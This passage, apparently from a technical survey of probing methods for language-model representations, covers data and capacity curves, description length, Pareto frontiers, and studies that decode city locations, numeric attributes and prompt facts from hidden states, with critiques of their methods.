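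Whitney and colleagues present both measures as independent of the dataset size n. This is true once there is enough data to reach the tolerance ε, but the ranking then depends on ε instead. The advantage is that an experimenter can justify ε by the performance she needs, whereas n is often arbitrary. She could require 90% accuracy, for example, since sample complexity works with accuracy as well as loss.

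For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs of the whole dataset and using its loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is attainable. For facts, this sets ε much too high, because the raw input is the city's name. A model trained on a few hundred names could learn little beyond spelling clues, so its loss might be 1.5 bits, and a probe on nearly any layer would reach that.

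Another option is to measure each curve against its own final loss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to estimate how much structure a model has absorbed from its training data. They call the method a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. In their experiments, the result was typically several times larger than a more rigorous estimate, though the two correlated well. Their quantity is a poor measure of accessibility because it is small both for simple data, where the loss drops quickly, and for random data, where it never drops. A table of random vectors would have a flat curve at 2 bits and no area above its final loss, so it would seem easier to read than either layer. Measuring the curves against a shared tolerance avoids this problem.

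### Reversals in real data

Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on images of handwritten digits and on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. The digit representations were the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. All probes were MLPs with two hidden layers. "Few" means 60 examples for digits and 461 for tagging; "many" means 31,936 and 474,838. Losses and codelengths are in nats, and the tolerance is 0.1:

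| Representation | Loss, few | Loss, many | Codelength, few | Codelength, many | Surplus | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, photo network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 123 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Digits, pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Digits, autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | 94 | 4,898 | Over 1,705 | Over 31,936 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 885 | 92,403 | Over 40,883 | Over 474,838 |
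| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

As the training set grew, the autoencoder's representation went from the lowest loss of the three to the highest. At 31,936 examples, the pixels already had a lower loss than the autoencoder's representation, but their codelength was still slightly longer. In ELMo, the layer 0 word embeddings had the shortest codelength at 461 examples and by far the longest at 474,838. At the small sizes, no representation had reached the tolerance, and both new measures gave only lower bounds.

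The part-of-speech codelengths warrant some caution. By definition, a codelength can exceed the surplus by at most ε per example, or 46 nats for 461 examples. The digit results stay within this limit, but for the three ELMo layers at 461 examples, the reported codelengths exceed the reported surpluses by 406 to 481, so the two calculations must have differed. Both put the layers in the same order, so the reversal doesn't seem to depend on the discrepancy.

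### Noise and the horizontal scale

Each point on a curve comes from a finite sample of training and test examples, so two curves may appear to cross by chance. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate how many examples a comparison needs. The experimenter runs a small pilot study and sets a margin equal to half the difference in accuracy between two set-ups. The experimenter then finds the training size at which a generalisation bound keeps each accuracy within that margin of the best possible. For vectors with 4,096 components and a margin of 5 points, they calculate that 40,000 examples are needed.

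That number comes from a mistake in counting the possible probes. Zhu and colleagues multiply the 4,097 weights by the 2³² values each can take, but the number of combinations is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. Their simulations support the recommended sizes better than the bound does, because statistical tests at those sizes detected the difference at least 80% of the time. In any case, few sets of entities are that large.

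Comparing methods on the same training subsets makes better use of a small dataset. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares ways of representing documents by training the same kind of probe on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class. It draws five random subsets at each size, uses the same subsets for every method, and averages the differences in accuracy within each subset. An experimenter can compare layers A and B in the same way, so that a lucky choice of training cities helps both layers.

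*Beyond Token Scale* then summarises each curve by the area under it when plotted against the logarithm of the number of labels, which gives every doubling of the labels equal weight. Codelength gives every example equal weight, so half the weight in the city dataset falls on the last 512 cities. If the final losses persisted, layer B would overtake layer A at 2,688 cities by codelength, but only at nearly six million by the logarithmic area, measured from 64 training cities. The logarithmic scale therefore suits someone who mainly wants to know how well a probe does with few labels.

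### Measuring the capacity of a probe

A capacity curve holds the training data fixed and varies the probe. The horizontal axis can be any quantity that limits what the probe can compute.

For linear probes, one such quantity is the rank of the weight matrix W. Another is the nuclear norm. Any matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts of stretching are its singular values. The rank counts the singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm adds them up. To limit the norm, the experimenter minimises

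loss + λ‖W‖*

where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, and a larger λ gives a simpler probe. Unlike the rank, the norm can vary continuously, but it depends on the scale of the hidden states. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, the same predictions need weights only a tenth as large. The experimenter should therefore rescale all layers to the same variance before comparing them by norm.

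Capacity curves for MLP probes usually vary the number of hidden units. Researchers can also limit the number of inputs to either kind of probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They kept the k numbers whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data, and trained a linear probe on those. With 1,024 training examples, the average AUROC over their 113 tasks rose with k.

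None of these axes allows a fair comparison between a linear probe and an MLP. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore also measured capacity by what a probe can memorise (*Pareto Probing*, 2020). They shuffled the training labels, trained the same kind of probe on them, and recorded its accuracy on those training examples. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, so the probe cannot fit the labels just by identifying the word.

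### Pareto frontiers

Some of the researchers who argued for always using the best probe changed their position in *Pareto Probing*. Pimentel and colleagues now say that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal. If accuracy is all that counts, probing measures the sentence instead of the representation, while pursuing simplicity alone favours representations nobody would want.

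"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the curve as one number. The experimenter has to choose a maximum complexity because the area would otherwise be infinite.

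The highest rank included on the axis can decide which layer has the larger hypervolume. Suppose linear probes of rank 1, 2 and 3 reach 45%, 70% and 90% accuracy on regions at layer C, and 60%, 75% and 80% at layer D. Averaged over the three ranks, layer D has the larger hypervolume, 0.72 against 0.68. With four regions, ranks above 3 can't improve a linear probe, so both curves are flat beyond rank 3. But if the experimenter extends the axis to rank 6, layer C has the larger hypervolume, 0.79 against 0.76. Pimentel and colleagues recommend showing the curve along with the hypervolume.

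They trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs for each combination of language, task and representation. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling and full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. Some of the hypervolumes were:

| Representation | English tagging, nuclear norm | English tagging, shuffled labels | English parsing, shuffled labels | Marathi tagging, nuclear norm | Marathi tagging, shuffled labels |
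|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| fastText | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| One-hot | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Random vectors | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

BERT is only slightly ahead of fastText, which ignores context, in English tagging, but well ahead in parsing. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy to be informative, and note that a dictionary that returns each word's most common tag gets 86% right in English. In Marathi, the ranking of BERT and fastText depends on the complexity measure, so a hypervolume means little unless that measure is reported with it.

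At the simple end of the nuclear-norm axis, one-hot codes gave higher accuracy than BERT in every language. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the importance of word identity. A very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, which a one-hot code represents on its own, while BERT's vectors mix it with the context.

There is probably a second reason. In these experiments, the one-hot representation included a vector for each word that training adjusted along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm measures only the probe's weights, so making the word vectors ten times as long and the weights a tenth as large lowers the norm without changing the probe's predictions. The one-hot probe can therefore store a tag for every word in a lookup table that the norm doesn't measure. A fair comparison would include that table in the probe's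 complexity, as a description length does.

Pimentel and colleagues also relate the nuclear norm to description length by deriving it from a normal prior over the weights. The derivation doesn't hold because it equates the square of the nuclear norm with the sum of the squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 4, the squared norm is 49 and the sum of squares is 25. A normal prior instead corresponds to ordinary weight decay.

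Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) measured complexity in bits to compare very different probes in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. One was an MLP whose hidden layer they limited to ranks from 1 to 768. The other switched off parts of BERT and left the remaining weights unchanged, and each switch counted as one bit. On tagging and parsing, the second probe stayed accurate with only 72 switches, one for each large weight matrix, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply below about 20,000 bits. On named entity recognition, the second probe scored 87.9 on trained BERT and 30.8 on BERT with random weights, compared with 84.8 and 53.3 for an MLP.

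The 72-bit figure excludes the final classifier, which has thousands of weights and which both methods must also train. The method also measures what a model can do with some of its parts removed, which is different from what could be read from one hidden state at a city's last token.

### Choosing an axis for facts

Rank is the most natural measure of capacity for a linear probe, but for many facts it gives very few points to plot. Ranks above K − 1 add nothing for an attribute with K values, so the four regions allow three points. An attribute with two values, such as whether a city has a seaport, allows only one point, which isn't enough for a curve. All 113 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks have two values, so rank couldn't have given them a curve, but varying the number of inputs did.

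Even with more values, a probe's success at low rank is weak evidence about what the model has stored. In the example of 20 countries and four currencies, suppose the hidden states contain only the country. If the 20 country averages are linearly independent, then for any choice of 20 positions on a line, some direction projects the averages to those positions. A rank-1 probe can therefore use a direction that groups the countries by currency and divide the line into four intervals, one for each currency. The rank curve would start at its maximum, just as it would if the model had a direction for currency.

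Measuring capacity by how well probes memorise shuffled labels may not distinguish between them. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 components can usually fit any labels for 512 cities. Every unrestricted linear probe and every reasonably wide MLP would then score 100% on shuffled labels and have the same position on the capacity axis. Limiting the number of inputs or adding weight decay can separate the probes, but the experimenter could then plot the number of inputs or the weight decay directly.

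### Varying both at once

A data curve depends on the capacity of the probe, and a capacity curve depends on the amount of data. A wide MLP may do worse than a linear probe when both are trained on 64 cities and better when both are trained on 512. Probe performance is a function of both variables, and each curve varies one while holding the other fixed.

Taking the best probe at each training size is one way to reduce the surface to a single curve. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with five methods, including logistic regression and MLPs, at 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. They chose the method on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They then added probes on sparse autoencoders to the choices, expecting the more interpretable inputs to help when data were scarce. The added probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any size.

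Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, do something similar for codelength. Several probes of different sizes learn from the same sequence of labels. Before each new label, the code combines their predictions, giving more weight to probes that have recently done well and allowing for the best probe to change. This flexibility adds little to the codelength. With two kinds of probe and one switch among 1,024 cities, their formula gives 12 bits, with 1 to identify each of the two probes and 10 to specify when the switch happens.

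Li and colleagues tested the method on image models, with probes ranging from linear to seven hidden layers. On ordinary photographs, probes with no hidden layer or one mostly gave the shortest codelength, while tasks about position, distance or counting usually needed more layers. The ranking of the image models changed with the probe. One model ranked third of six with linear probes, fifth with MLPs and sixth by codelength. Its average rank over 19 datasets changed little, from 3.82 to 4.45 and 4.42, compared with the threshold of 1.89 for a significant difference between two models.

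### Reading a curve that rises early, late or never

Knowledge is accessible in this sense if a small probe can learn to decode it from few examples. Accuracy then rises early on both the data and capacity axes. A probe can also quickly learn a clue in the input, such as the word "San", so the experimenter should draw the same curve for the input embeddings. The gap between the two curves is more informative than the height of either.

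The start of the data curve can also reveal a map that the probe learned from its labels. Suppose again that the hidden states clearly separate either the 20 countries or only the four currencies, and that an ideal reader learns from randomly chosen cities. Its approximate accuracy on new cities is:

| Training cities | Country only | Currency only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | At least 90% |
| 20 | 73% | Over 99% |
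| 64 | 97% | 100% |

The difference has almost vanished by 64 cities, so the data curve, like the online code, needs to start with some very small training sets.

If the curve rises only after many training examples, the attribute may vary little compared with everything else in the layer's hidden state, so that a probe needs many cities to find it. The probe may also have so many weights that it overfits when there are few examples. Repeating the curve with stronger weight decay or fewer input dimensions helps to separate these causes. If the curve then rises with fewer examples, the probe caused at least some of the delay.

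If accuracy rises only at higher probe capacity, with linear probes failing and MLPs succeeding, it is unclear whether the MLP read the attribute or computed it. Barez and colleagues advise validating such a result cautiously. More training data won't settle the question, because an MLP can quickly learn a simple combination such as XOR.

If the curve never rises, the experimenter should extend the other axis before drawing a conclusion. More capacity solves XOR, for example, but doesn't help with a table of random vectors. A wide MLP can also stay at chance on a real layer if it has too few examples, so a flat curve from a single large probe is weak evidence that the attribute is inaccessible. If small and large probes all stay flat up to 512 cities, the attribute is inaccessible to those probes with that much data. A probe from another family, or one trained on 5,000 cities, could still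 succeed.

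## Entity attributes decoded from language models

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether a probe could predict a city's location and population from a language model's hidden states for the city's name. The prompts were sentences such as "She moved to X", which contain no information about where X is. Anything the probe found beyond clues in the name must have come from the model's training. Other studies put a statement in the prompt, which need not be true, and test whether a probe can recover it from later hidden states. Those results show how a model processes its prompt.

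### Where cities are

Liétard and colleagues used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They averaged the hidden states of each name's tokens over the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and compared them with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. On a random 80% of the cities, they trained a linear regression with a penalty on large weights and an MLP with 100 hidden units. As a control, they shuffled the locations or populations among the cities and trained new probes, ten times over. Their measure was

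error reduction = 1 − (error on real values) / (average error on shuffled values)

where the error is the distance in kilometres for location and the squared error for population. The results for cities were:

| Model | Location, linear | Location, MLP | Population, linear | Population, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.498 | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| BERT, base | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.539 | 0.694 |
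| BERT, large | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.550 | 0.704 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.398 | 0.466 | 0.403 | 0.696 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.466 | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.624 |

The probes missed the true location by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encoded little more geographic information than Word2Vec.

The control rules out luck as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be using clues in the spelling of city names. It could also be recognising a city's country and have learned where that country is, since most test cities share a country with some training cities.

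Error reduction can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe overfits the shuffled populations so badly that its squared error on new cities is twice the variance. A probe that does no better on the real populations than guessing the average would then have an error reduction of 50%. Similarly, when linear probes predicted the populations of countries, the probe on GPT-2 had the largest error but also the highest error reduction, 0.372, because its error on the shuffled values was so high.

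The MLP predicts city population better than the linear probe for every model except Word2Vec, perhaps because a few cities have tens of millions of inhabitants and most have far fewer. If the hidden states encode the logarithm of population along one direction, a linear probe for the population itself will do badly, while an MLP can undo the logarithm. Training both probes to predict the logarithm would test this.

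Liétard and colleagues also trained an MLP to predict whether two countries share a border. It was right for 81% to 87% of pairs, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels. But a random split of pairs puts most countries in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn which countries are islands and which have many neighbours. Shuffling the labels removes that information too, so the control doesn't measure how much it contributed to the accuracy.

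### Holding out whole countries

Probes on larger models did much better. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the last token of each name at every layer of the Llama-2 and Pythia models. Their six datasets had about 20,000 to 40,000 names each and covered places, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. For comparison, they also trained MLPs with 256 hidden units.

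Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had only learned where each country is. If the hidden states contain a feature for each country and nothing else about location, a linear probe can give each feature a weight equal to the country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. Comparing linear probes with MLPs can't detect this, because the linear probe succeeds either way. To test for it, they left one whole country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on places there. For the other datasets, they left out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year.

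They scored this test by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places that the probe puts closer to the true location than the place itself. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing 0.5. The results for Llama-2-70B were:

| Dataset | Linear R² | MLP R² | Proximity error, ordinary split | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
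| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes located countries left out of their training data with an error of 0.164, which would not be possible if the hidden states had only unrelated country features. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the hidden states could still have broader features, such as one for each continent. They found that the probes usually placed a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, and took this as weak evidence that the model represents location in its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert to geographic ones.

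The small increases for dates are less informative because a missing century usually has other centuries on both sides, so a probe can interpolate between them. For New York City, an error of 0.433 for a missing borough is close to guessing. In Garg's reanalysis, spelling alone also predicted those locations about as well as the hidden states did, so there is little evidence that the probes found stored knowledge of the city.

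A probe could also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with another for the latitude of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole types of entity. The error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, but for art and entertainment it rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

Later studies used similar designs. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applied linear probes to models of many sizes, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset and splitting method. *More than Correlation* (2023) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict city coordinates from each layer of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. It interpreted high accuracy as a sign of high mutual information, although mutual information is the same for every network that keeps city names distinct.

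### How many components a number needs

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) plots capacity curves for six numeric attributes, including birth year, population and elevation. For each attribute, Heinzerling and Inui chose 1,000 well-known entities and asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They used the hidden state at the name's last token to predict the model's numeric answer, whether or not it was correct.

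Their probe was partial least squares regression, which works as follows:

1. Find the direction along which the hidden states covary most with the target.
2. Record each hidden state's position along that direction, and subtract this part from the hidden state.
3. Repeat until there are k components.
4. Predict the target from the k positions with a linear regression.

With seven components, R² for birth year was 0.91. The best R² was at least 0.79 for every attribute except elevation, where it was 0.43. Across the models tested, two or three components were generally enough to reach 80% of the maximum R², and two to six were generally enough to reach 95%.

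A hidden state has 5,120 components and there are only 1,000 entities, so a regression with enough components could fit any list of numbers. Control regressions on shuffled targets and on random vectors had no predictive power, which rules out this kind of overfitting. They don't rule out that the regression relies on spelling clues or, for latitude and longitude, on a map from countries to coordinates.

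Heinzerling and Inui describe the result as attributes encoded in low-dimensional subspaces. But the number of components that the regression needs can be larger than the number of dimensions that the attribute occupies. Let a hidden state have two components,

h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n

where y is the attribute and n is unrelated variation with the same variance. The attribute affects only h₁, so it occupies one direction. Since h₂ doesn't covary with y, the first partial least squares component is h₁, which gives an R² of only 0.5. With a second component the regression can compute h₁ − h₂ = y and R² rises to 1. The second component cancels interference, and contains none of the attribute. In fact, a regression with a single numeric target always ends up as one weighted sum of the hidden state's components, whatever k is.

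Gurnee and Tegmark drew a similar curve with principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, which are chosen without using the attribute. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². A probe therefore needed fewer components to put places roughly in order than to predict their coordinates. They also found that the first several components separated types of entity, such as cities and lakes. The curve thus depends partly on what else varies in the dataset, and the same attribute might need fewer components if the dataset contained only cities.

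The two studies differ in the text that precedes the name. Heinzerling and Inui put their question there, so the hidden state could already reflect a search for a birth year. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the relevant fact barely affected their probes' performance, while putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it.

### Facts that a model has memorised

A model can memorise a fact without making it decodable at the entity's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* by training language models on biographies of invented people. They used a probe to predict each of a biography's six attributes, such as the person's employer, from earlier points in the text.

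When the training data had one biography per person, the probe predicted the company with 2% accuracy until the token just before the company's name, where accuracy rose to 100%. The model had memorised the biographies, but it could retrieve the company only after processing the sentences that led up to it. When each person instead had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes before the text had mentioned any of them.

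The probe was somewhat more powerful than an ordinary linear one. Besides a linear classifier, it included a small trained change to the model's input embeddings, with about 100,000 parameters in GPT-2 small. This extra power makes the 2% stronger evidence that the company was inaccessible, but it makes the near-perfect scores slightly weaker evidence for linear decoding from unmodified hidden states.

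The difference also showed up in the models' answers. According to Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models that had memorised one biography per person and were then trained on questions about some of the people averaged 9.7% accuracy on questions about the others. With varied biographies, accuracy exceeded 96.6%. Mixing the questions into the original training raised accuracy to over 85% even with single biographies.

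The experiments suggest one reason a probe might fail on obscure names of real entities. The model may have seen the fact in only one or two contexts and may need those contexts to recall it.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, studied learned facts in an even more controlled setting. They made a table of 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, and for one task filled it with random whole numbers from 0 to 20. They then trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on every entry, along with questions such as which of three people is tallest. One version of the model answered directly, while another first wrote out the three heights as a simple chain of thought.

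A linear answer probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict the winning entity. A linear fact probe uses the hidden state at one entity in the question to predict that entity's value for the attribute being compared. The test questions used entities that had never appeared in the model's training comparisons, although the model had learned their values.

Pengmei and colleagues report results only for the answer probe. In the model that answered directly, the probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and was highest near the output. In the model with a chain of thought, it was high at every layer. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning steps, which simplify the remaining problem. By then the model has written facts from its training into its context, so the probe's high accuracy in the early layers doesn't show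 that the model retrieved the heights in those layers.

Results for the fact probe would be valuable because the design excludes most of the explanations that complicate studies of cities. Every entity is a single token, so a probe can't exploit its spelling. The values are random, so a probe can't infer them from a related fact such as a country. If one probe covers all the attributes, it can succeed only if the model has already selected the right value, because the entity's input embedding is the same whichever attribute the question is about.

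The remaining risk is that the probe memorises a value for each combination of entity and attribute. An entity-disjoint split would prevent this. The probe could then succeed only if the model encodes "12" in a similar way for different entities. The result would also be easy to express as V-information, because the entropy is known exactly (log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits per value).

### Facts in the prompt

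In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured V-information at each layer for facts supplied in the prompt. They chose 50 facts about well-known entities, such as the occupation of the film director Mike Flanagan. For each fact, they used ChatGPT to generate 100 passages supporting the truth and 100 supporting a false alternative. They gave Llama 2 chat models a passage followed by a question about the fact. A linear probe used the hidden states of the question's tokens to predict whether the passage supported the truth or the false alternative. They trained the probe on 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest.

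The question is the same after every passage, so the probe can't separate the two classes using only the model's stored knowledge of Flanagan and has to use something from the passage. At the question's last token, average V-information rose through the layers, most steeply in the early ones, although in the 70-billion-parameter model it fell in the last few. Tokens such as "Mike" and "occupation" had high values at lower layers than tokens such as "What" did.

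Ju and colleagues preferred V-information to accuracy because accuracy was so high in many layers that it hid the differences between them. Unlike the standard definition, their version adds 0.01 to each probability before taking the logarithm. This limits the penalty for a single mistake to 6.6 bits and the V-information for two equally likely classes to 0.99 bits.

The result doesn't show that the model linked the occupation to Flanagan. A passage about a director mentions films, so the probe may only detect that the earlier text was about films. In another experiment, the passages gave one of four random passwords for the president's laptop. Passwords have no topic, but the probe could still detect the characters of one password anywhere in the context. A stricter test would use pairs of passages with the same words, where Flanagan is the director and another person is the baker in one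 passage, and the roles are swapped in the other.

The same problem affects Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with six spatial relations and 61 everyday objects. The probes read the last token before the full stop and predicted the relation. Training and test sentences used different objects. Accuracy was:

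| Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Memorised pairs of objects couldn't have helped much even without the split that rules them out, because the dataset combines every pair with every relation. The more likely shortcut is the relation word itself. Attention can carry "above" from the middle of the sentence to its end, and a linear probe can detect it there even if the model has no representation of space. The experiment did not control for this. An untrained model might also score well, since its attention mixes in earlier words.

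Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the vector for "below" is the opposite of the vector for "above". They reversed one vector and measured the angle between the two, which would be zero for exact opposites. At layer 24 the angle was 63 degrees in the full hidden space and 12 degrees after a projection that kept only the main directions of variation. They also added the vectors for two relations, such as "above" and "right", and compared the sum with the vector for the diagonal position. The average angle was 67 degrees before projection and 6 degrees after it. The relations therefore combine roughly as in ordinary space within the projection, but the projection discards much of what distinguishes the vectors. A diagonal description also mentions both relations, so adding up the effects of its words could produce part of this pattern.

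A better test of a spatial model would use relations that the prompt implies but doesn't state. If the prompt says that the cup is above the table and the table is above the book, a probe could predict where the cup is relative to the book. This would probably be harder, since Yang and colleagues' probes were less accurate on directions that the model had to infer than on turns that the prompt stated.

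### Relations read from attention heads

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used more natural sentences, taken from FewRel, a dataset that labels each sentence with the relation between two entities, such as "child" or "constellation". They removed both names from a sentence and had a language model write it out again with the blanks filled in. A linear probe predicted the relation just before the model wrote the second name.

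An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own mixture of information from earlier tokens. The contribution of head k at position t is

Δₖ(t) = Wₖ Σⱼ αₖ(t, j) vₖ(j)

where vₖ(j) is the vector the head computes from token j, αₖ(t, j) is the weight it gives that token, and Wₖ is a fixed matrix. The layer adds up the contributions of all its heads. Popovič and Färber compared probes that read the combined attention state with probes that read the heads separately. They also tested contributions from the last token of the first entity alone.

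In each trial, they drew five relations with five training sentences each, kept the 3,000 numbers that best picked out each relation, and tested the probe on other sentences. Chance is 20%, and the average accuracies were:

| Input to the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention state | 86.79% | 75.06% |
| Separate heads | 91.09% | 89.66% |
| First entity only, heads combined | 59.85% | 59.58% |
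| First entity only, separate heads | 64.59% | 65.29% |

A probe on separate heads receives each head's contribution, while later layers of the model receive only the total. A linear probe on separate heads can match any linear probe on their sum by giving every head the same weights, and it can also use differences between heads that the sum hides. Selecting 3,000 numbers per relation makes this comparison less exact. The higher accuracy makes separate heads a good choice for classifying relations, but the full state is more relevant for judging how accessible a relation is to the rest of the model.

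The low scores for the first entity make sense because the sentence, not the entity, determines the relation. The scores are still far above chance, perhaps because the kind of entity limits which relations are possible. For example, a star can belong to a constellation but can't have a child.

Popovič and Färber then made the task harder, with 16 relations and sentences that could mention the entities in either order. The average F₁ score fell to between 66.81% and 72.13%, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for "constellation". Scores were lower for relations that had many possible objects in Wikidata, a public database of facts, or that linked entities which tended to have several other relations too. A pair of entities with several relations might activate all of them, making the right one harder to separate. Popovič and Färber note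 that these are only correlations and that their analysis can't distinguish between the possible causes.

Relations whose example sentences used similar words were also easier to classify, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary. The probe is linear and each head's contribution is a sum over tokens, so Popovič and Färber could divide the probe's score exactly among the words of the prompt. In a sentence about a bridge that crosses a river, for example, both "crosses" and "bridge" supported the relation "crosses".

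Popovič and Färber compared these scores with how typical each word was of the predicted relation in the training sentences. The correlation was only about 0.1, although nearly half of the positive evidence came from words typical of the relation. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probes' mistakes were consistent with a vocabulary shortcut. They conclude that the probes do not base their decisions mainly on vocabulary.

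The share of mistakes only weakly supports this conclusion. A vocabulary shortcut usually gives the right answer, so most of its effect would be among the correct predictions. Training a word-count classifier on the same 80 sentences would directly measure how well vocabulary alone predicts the answer, much as Choo and colleagues' text classifiers did for user requests.

Even a probe that passed this test would be reading a relation from the prompt, because the sentence about a mother and her child still contains the word "mother" after the names are removed. The model must recall the missing name from training, but the probe doesn't predict that name.

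### Existing results in bits

Ju and colleagues applied V-information to facts in the prompt, while the studies of learned facts above mostly report accuracy or R². For numeric attributes, though, −½ log₂(1 − R²) gives the V-information if the predictors can choose their variance. For Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes on Llama-2-70B and Garg's spelling-only predictors, the values are:

| Attribute | Hidden state | Spelling only | Difference |
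|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world places | 1.75 bits | 0.68 bits | 1.07 bits |
| Coordinates, New York City places | 0.32 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Dates, historical figures | 1.30 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.64 bits |

Spelling accounts for over a third of the information about world places and about half of the information about historical figures. The numbers for places are approximate values per coordinate, because the published R² averages latitude and longitude.

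Converting R² to bits also changes the comparison between linear and MLP probes. On world places, the MLP raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926, which Gurnee and Tegmark describe as a minimal improvement. In bits, the increase is from 1.75 to 1.88 per coordinate. When R² is close to 1, even a small increase removes a sizeable share of the remaining error, in this case 17%. The MLP might have learned to correct the linear prediction by itself, so the improvement doesn't show that the model encodes location nonlinearly.

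A codelength can't be calculated from these results, because the calculation requires the loss at several training set sizes. Some of those sizes would have to be small to show whether the hidden states contain coordinates or only countries. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 places, and a probe trained on 80% of them has ample data to learn where each country is.

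## What the probe reads and what the model uses

A fact can be accessible to a probe but not to the model's later layers, or to someone who asks the model a question. A probe is trained on labelled examples to find the fact. The later layers have fixed weights and can use only the information those weights extract, and a user sees only what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict the locations of cities well, but their accuracy alone doesn't show that Llama-2 uses the same directions to answer geography questions.

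### Removing an attribute

One way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove it from the hidden states and see whether the output gets worse. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT. They gave it sentences with the verb missing, such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", and checked whether it preferred "goes" to "go". To get this right, BERT has to use the fact that "boy" is singular. The procedure was:

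1. Train a linear probe to predict number from the hidden states at one layer, and call its weight vector θ.
2. Remove the part of each hidden state r that lies along θ, which gives r′ = r − θ(θ·r)/‖θ‖².
3. Train a new probe on the results and repeat until no linear probe can predict number.
4. Put the altered hidden states back into BERT and measure its accuracy on the missing verbs.

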